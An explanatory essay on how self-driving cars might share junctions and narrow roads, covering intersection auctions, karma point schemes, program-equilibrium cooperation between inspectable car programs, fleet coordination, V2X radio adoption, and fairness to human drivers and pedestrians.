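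A junction manager that serves cars in order of arrival gives a passenger who is late for a flight the same priority as one who is going shopping. *LIDSA* (2026), a proposal for junctions without signals, still lists this as a weakness of booking systems.

In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, Carlino, Boyles and Stone let cars bid to go next through an intersection. In their example, the car at the front of one lane bids 30 cents, and a car behind it adds 20 cents to get the lane moving. Their total of 50 cents beats the 40 cents bid in another lane. The winners pay only the runner-up's total, divided in proportion to their bids, so the front car pays 24 cents and the one behind pays 16.

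Charging the winner the second-highest bid makes lying about urgency less useful. When cars bid separately, a car's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bids more than going first is worth to it, it risks winning at a price above that value, and if it bids less, it risks losing a turn that was worth the price. This reasoning is weaker when cars combine their bids, because the car behind might keep its 20 cents and hope that others pay. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) is one attempt to design junction auctions in which honesty is the best strategy.

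A program called a wallet bids for the passenger at each junction, dividing what remains of the trip's budget equally among the junctions still to come. Carlino and colleagues added "system bids", which multiply the bids of cars that have waited a long time or whose movement would help the traffic flow. They simulated 30,000 trips in each of four American cities, with budgets from $0 to $5. The table shows average trip times in minutes.

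| City | First come, first served | Auction | Auction with system bids | Equal bids with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 81 | 77 | 72 | 78 |
| Baton Rouge | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Seattle | 79 | 44 | 58 | 60 |
| San Francisco | 31 | 27 | 26 | 27 |

Auctions with system bids shortened trips by 10% to 26% in all four cities. When every driver bid the same amount (last column), trips outside Austin were nearly as short. The drivers' money therefore contributed little, and most of the improvement came from the system bids and from replacing the fixed order. Levin and Boyles also doubt the value of the bids. Their comparison in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment* suggests that auctions beat first come, first served because they make the order more random.

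The main objection to auctions is that richer people can buy priority. The survey *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) warns that cars which keep losing may wait indefinitely. System bids partly address this by adding 1 cent to a stalled car's bid and multiplying the total by the number of seconds the car has waited. After a minute, a car with no money counts as bidding 60 cents and beats a new arrival that bids 50. This limits the wait, but a rich passenger will still usually go before a poor one in the same hurry, because bids depend on what people can afford as well as how much they mind the delay.

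### Earning points by waiting

In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) ask how self-driving cars could do as well as human drivers, whose politeness they attribute largely to an evolved concern for others. They propose leaving the cars selfish but giving each one a balance of points, called karma.

When two cars meet, each bids some of its points. The higher bidder goes first and gives the points it bid to the car that waits. A coin toss settles ties. A car that is in no hurry is better off losing, because waiting does little harm and earns it points to use on a day when it is late.

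Suppose cars A and B meet six times and start with 10 points each. A car bids half of its points if it is in a hurry and a fifth if it isn't, both rounded down. The last column shows who would wait if the cars alternated, starting with A.

| Meeting | In a hurry | Bids (A, B) | Goes first | Points afterwards (A, B) | Who waits if they alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5, 2 | A | 5, 15 | B |
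| 2 | B | 1, 7 | B | 12, 8 | A |
| 3 | B | 2, 4 | B | 16, 4 | B, in a hurry |
| 4 | Both | 8, 2 | A | 8, 12 | A, in a hurry |
| 5 | Neither | 1, 2 | B | 10, 10 | B |
| 6 | A | 5, 2 | A | 5, 15 | A, in a hurry |

If each wait lasts 10 seconds, the total delay is 60 seconds with either method, and each car waits three times. Karma changes only when each car waits. When the cars alternate, a car in a hurry has to wait at three of the meetings. With karma this happens only at the fourth, where it is unavoidable because both cars are in a hurry. If a second of delay counts ten times as much for a car in a hurry, the total delay is equivalent to 330 ordinary seconds with alternation and 150 with karma.

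Two neighbours could reach much the same result by remembering favours. But karma lets a car earn points from one stranger and spend them on another, so cooperation no longer depends on meeting the same driver again.

The bidding rule in the example is arbitrary, and a selfish car would look for a better one. Censi and colleagues therefore calculated bidding strategies that no car would gain by abandoning, and simulated 200 cars that used them. Each car was in a hurry half the time. A delay carried a penalty of 3 units for a car in a hurry and none for other cars. Choosing which car goes first at random or by alternation would give an average penalty of 1.5 units per meeting, because both methods ignore urgency. A controller with data on every car's urgency could reduce this to 0.75, since a car in a hurry would have to wait only when it met another car in a hurry.

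Selfish cars with karma came very close to the controller's result when they gave a delay at their next meeting 85% of the weight of a delay now. They also shared the delays more evenly than a controller that considered only urgency. Cars that ignored future delays did much worse, because they spent all their karma whenever they were in a hurry.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, found similar results when cars were in a hurry only about a tenth of the time. They also tested giving the winner's payment to everyone instead of to the car that waited. This makes short-sighted cars less likely to run out of points, but somebody has to run a central account. When patient and impatient cars are mixed, the patient ones build up large balances and go first slightly more often. A small tax on points corrects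 this. At the rate they used, a car with 10 points loses half a point and a car with 20 loses 2.

### Cars that are always in a hurry

If a manager asked cars how urgent their trips were, every company would have a reason to exaggerate. With karma, a car that always claims to be in a hurry soon runs out of points. Elokda and colleagues tested a population in which 10% of the cars were in a hurry half the time and the rest a tenth of the time. A controller that always favoured urgency let the often-hurried cars go first in 68% of their meetings, but with karma they went first in 44%.

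But those cars really were in a hurry, so the same result disadvantages people with a genuine need. A nurse who drives between urgent visits all day would get no more priority than anyone else, and an ambulance would need priority outside the scheme. Elokda and colleagues say the designer can favour some users, for example by giving them extra points, but then somebody has to decide who deserves the extra points.

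Karma also avoids the objection about wealth as long as nobody can buy points, but buying them may be hard to prevent. A taxi company could charge passengers extra for a fast trip and spend more of its points on their cars. Wealthier passengers would then regain their advantage even though no points were openly sold.

Elokda and colleagues know of only one karma-like scheme in real use, in which American food banks receive "shares" and use them to bid for donated food. It has worked well. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes an online experiment in which people bid karma against randomly chosen opponents. No one seems to have tried karma, auctions or a booking system with self-driving cars in ordinary traffic, so the figures for all three come from simulations.

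### Reading each other's code

Unlike human drivers, programs can in principle inspect each other before they act to check whether a promise to cooperate will be kept. Tennenholtz studied games between such programs in 2004, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

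Suppose both players use a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining IsMeBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once, have no concern for each other and face no outside penalty.

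IsMeBot is fragile because it defects against a program that differs from it only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Cars from different companies would never pass its test. The 2016 paper studies more flexible programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, but the results can be hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some programs that seem bound to defect against each other cooperate, and vice versa.

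On the narrow road, the program would also need a tie-breaker between identical cars, such as a shared coin toss, which gives each car 8.5 on average. It would need a response to cars with different code too:

- If it yields to them, a rival that always goes straight gets 10, so companies will switch to the rival program.
- If it goes straight, the rival gets at most 7, but the threat is a crash, and a safe car cannot carry it out.
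- If it stops and refuses to back up, the rival gets at most 7, which is less than 8.5, so companies have no reason to switch.

Even then, fair turn-taking is only one possible result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any stable pair of fixed choices in the original game remains stable when players submit programs. One fleet could therefore always go straight while another always swerved, and neither company would gain by changing its program alone.

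Real cars are also much harder to inspect than IsMeBot. Their policies are large neural networks, companies keep them secret, and a car could show one program while running another. It might be more practical for a regulator to test each company's software and issue a certificate that its cars could send to other cars.

### One fleet or several

Two cars from the same fleet do not need to bargain, because their owner can decide which goes first. The standoffs in San Francisco involved only Waymo's cars, so the company's computers could in principle have told each car whether to go or wait. The owner can also take passengers into account, for example by having an empty taxi back up for one carrying somebody.

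Competing fleets need a common set of messages and rules. Without such a standard, Dresner and Stone point out, each car's software would have to account for the inner workings of every other kind of car it met. The fleets also need a reason to use the standard fairly. Karma gives even a company that cares only about its own journey times a reason to let a rival's car out of a side road, if the points are worth more to it than the 3 seconds it loses.

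A large fleet could still turn karma to its advantage. Its empty taxis could earn points by waiting at every junction, then pass them to taxis with passengers. This is efficient within limits, because waiting in an empty taxi delays no passengers. But the company could also send empty cars through busy junctions just to earn points, and a private owner with one car could not compete. Somebody independent of the fleets would have to decide whether cars may pool their points and check that the cars follow the rules. A dominant company has little reason to accept such a standard voluntarily, since most of the self-driving cars its cars meet are already its own.

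### What the radios do now

Engineers call the technology for these messages vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X. According to ITS America (2025), the United States has reserved radio spectrum for it since 1998. ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025) reports that the Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for the cellular version in November 2024, so agencies and companies no longer need temporary waivers to use it.

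Most cars still lack V2X radios, although the rules now permit them. Microwave Journal's *The challenges and opportunities with implementing V2X*, written before those rules, forecast that only 16% of the vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X, partly because no law required it. If 16% of the cars on the road had it, two cars meeting at random would both have it less than 3% of the time. Even then, they may be unable to communicate if their radios use different standards. ABI Research's *V2X Industry Landscape* describes competing standards, one of which Volkswagen chose for its European Golf.

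Recent demonstrations have focused on simpler tasks than bargaining. The US Department of Transportation and members of the industry association 5GAA held joint demonstrations near Washington in February 2025, according to 5GAA (2025). For a 2026 event in Sacramento, 5GAA advertised live hazard warnings and automatic toll payments. Automatic tolls show that a car can pay by radio, but cars don't set the price by competing for the same piece of road.

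### People who cannot take part

Human drivers cannot book a fraction of a second in a junction, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them and let self-driving cars book any gaps. When half the drivers were human, they waited no longer than at ordinary lights, and the self-driving cars waited slightly less. When only 5% were human, a different pattern of lights greatly reduced the average delay, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone think the benefit to the other 95% far outweighs this longer wait. But the drivers who wait longer may be those who cannot afford a newer car, which raises the objection about wealth even without bidding.

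Pedestrians are harder to accommodate, because a junction where cars narrowly miss each other leaves no safe gap for crossing on foot. The manager would have to hold the cars back at intervals to let people cross, which would use up some of the time that bookings save. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* includes mobile devices in its plans for V2X, so a phone might request a crossing for its owner, who could earn karma for waiting. But such a system wouldn't detect a child without a phone or anyone whose battery is flat, and a car has to yield to them without a booking, payment or karma.
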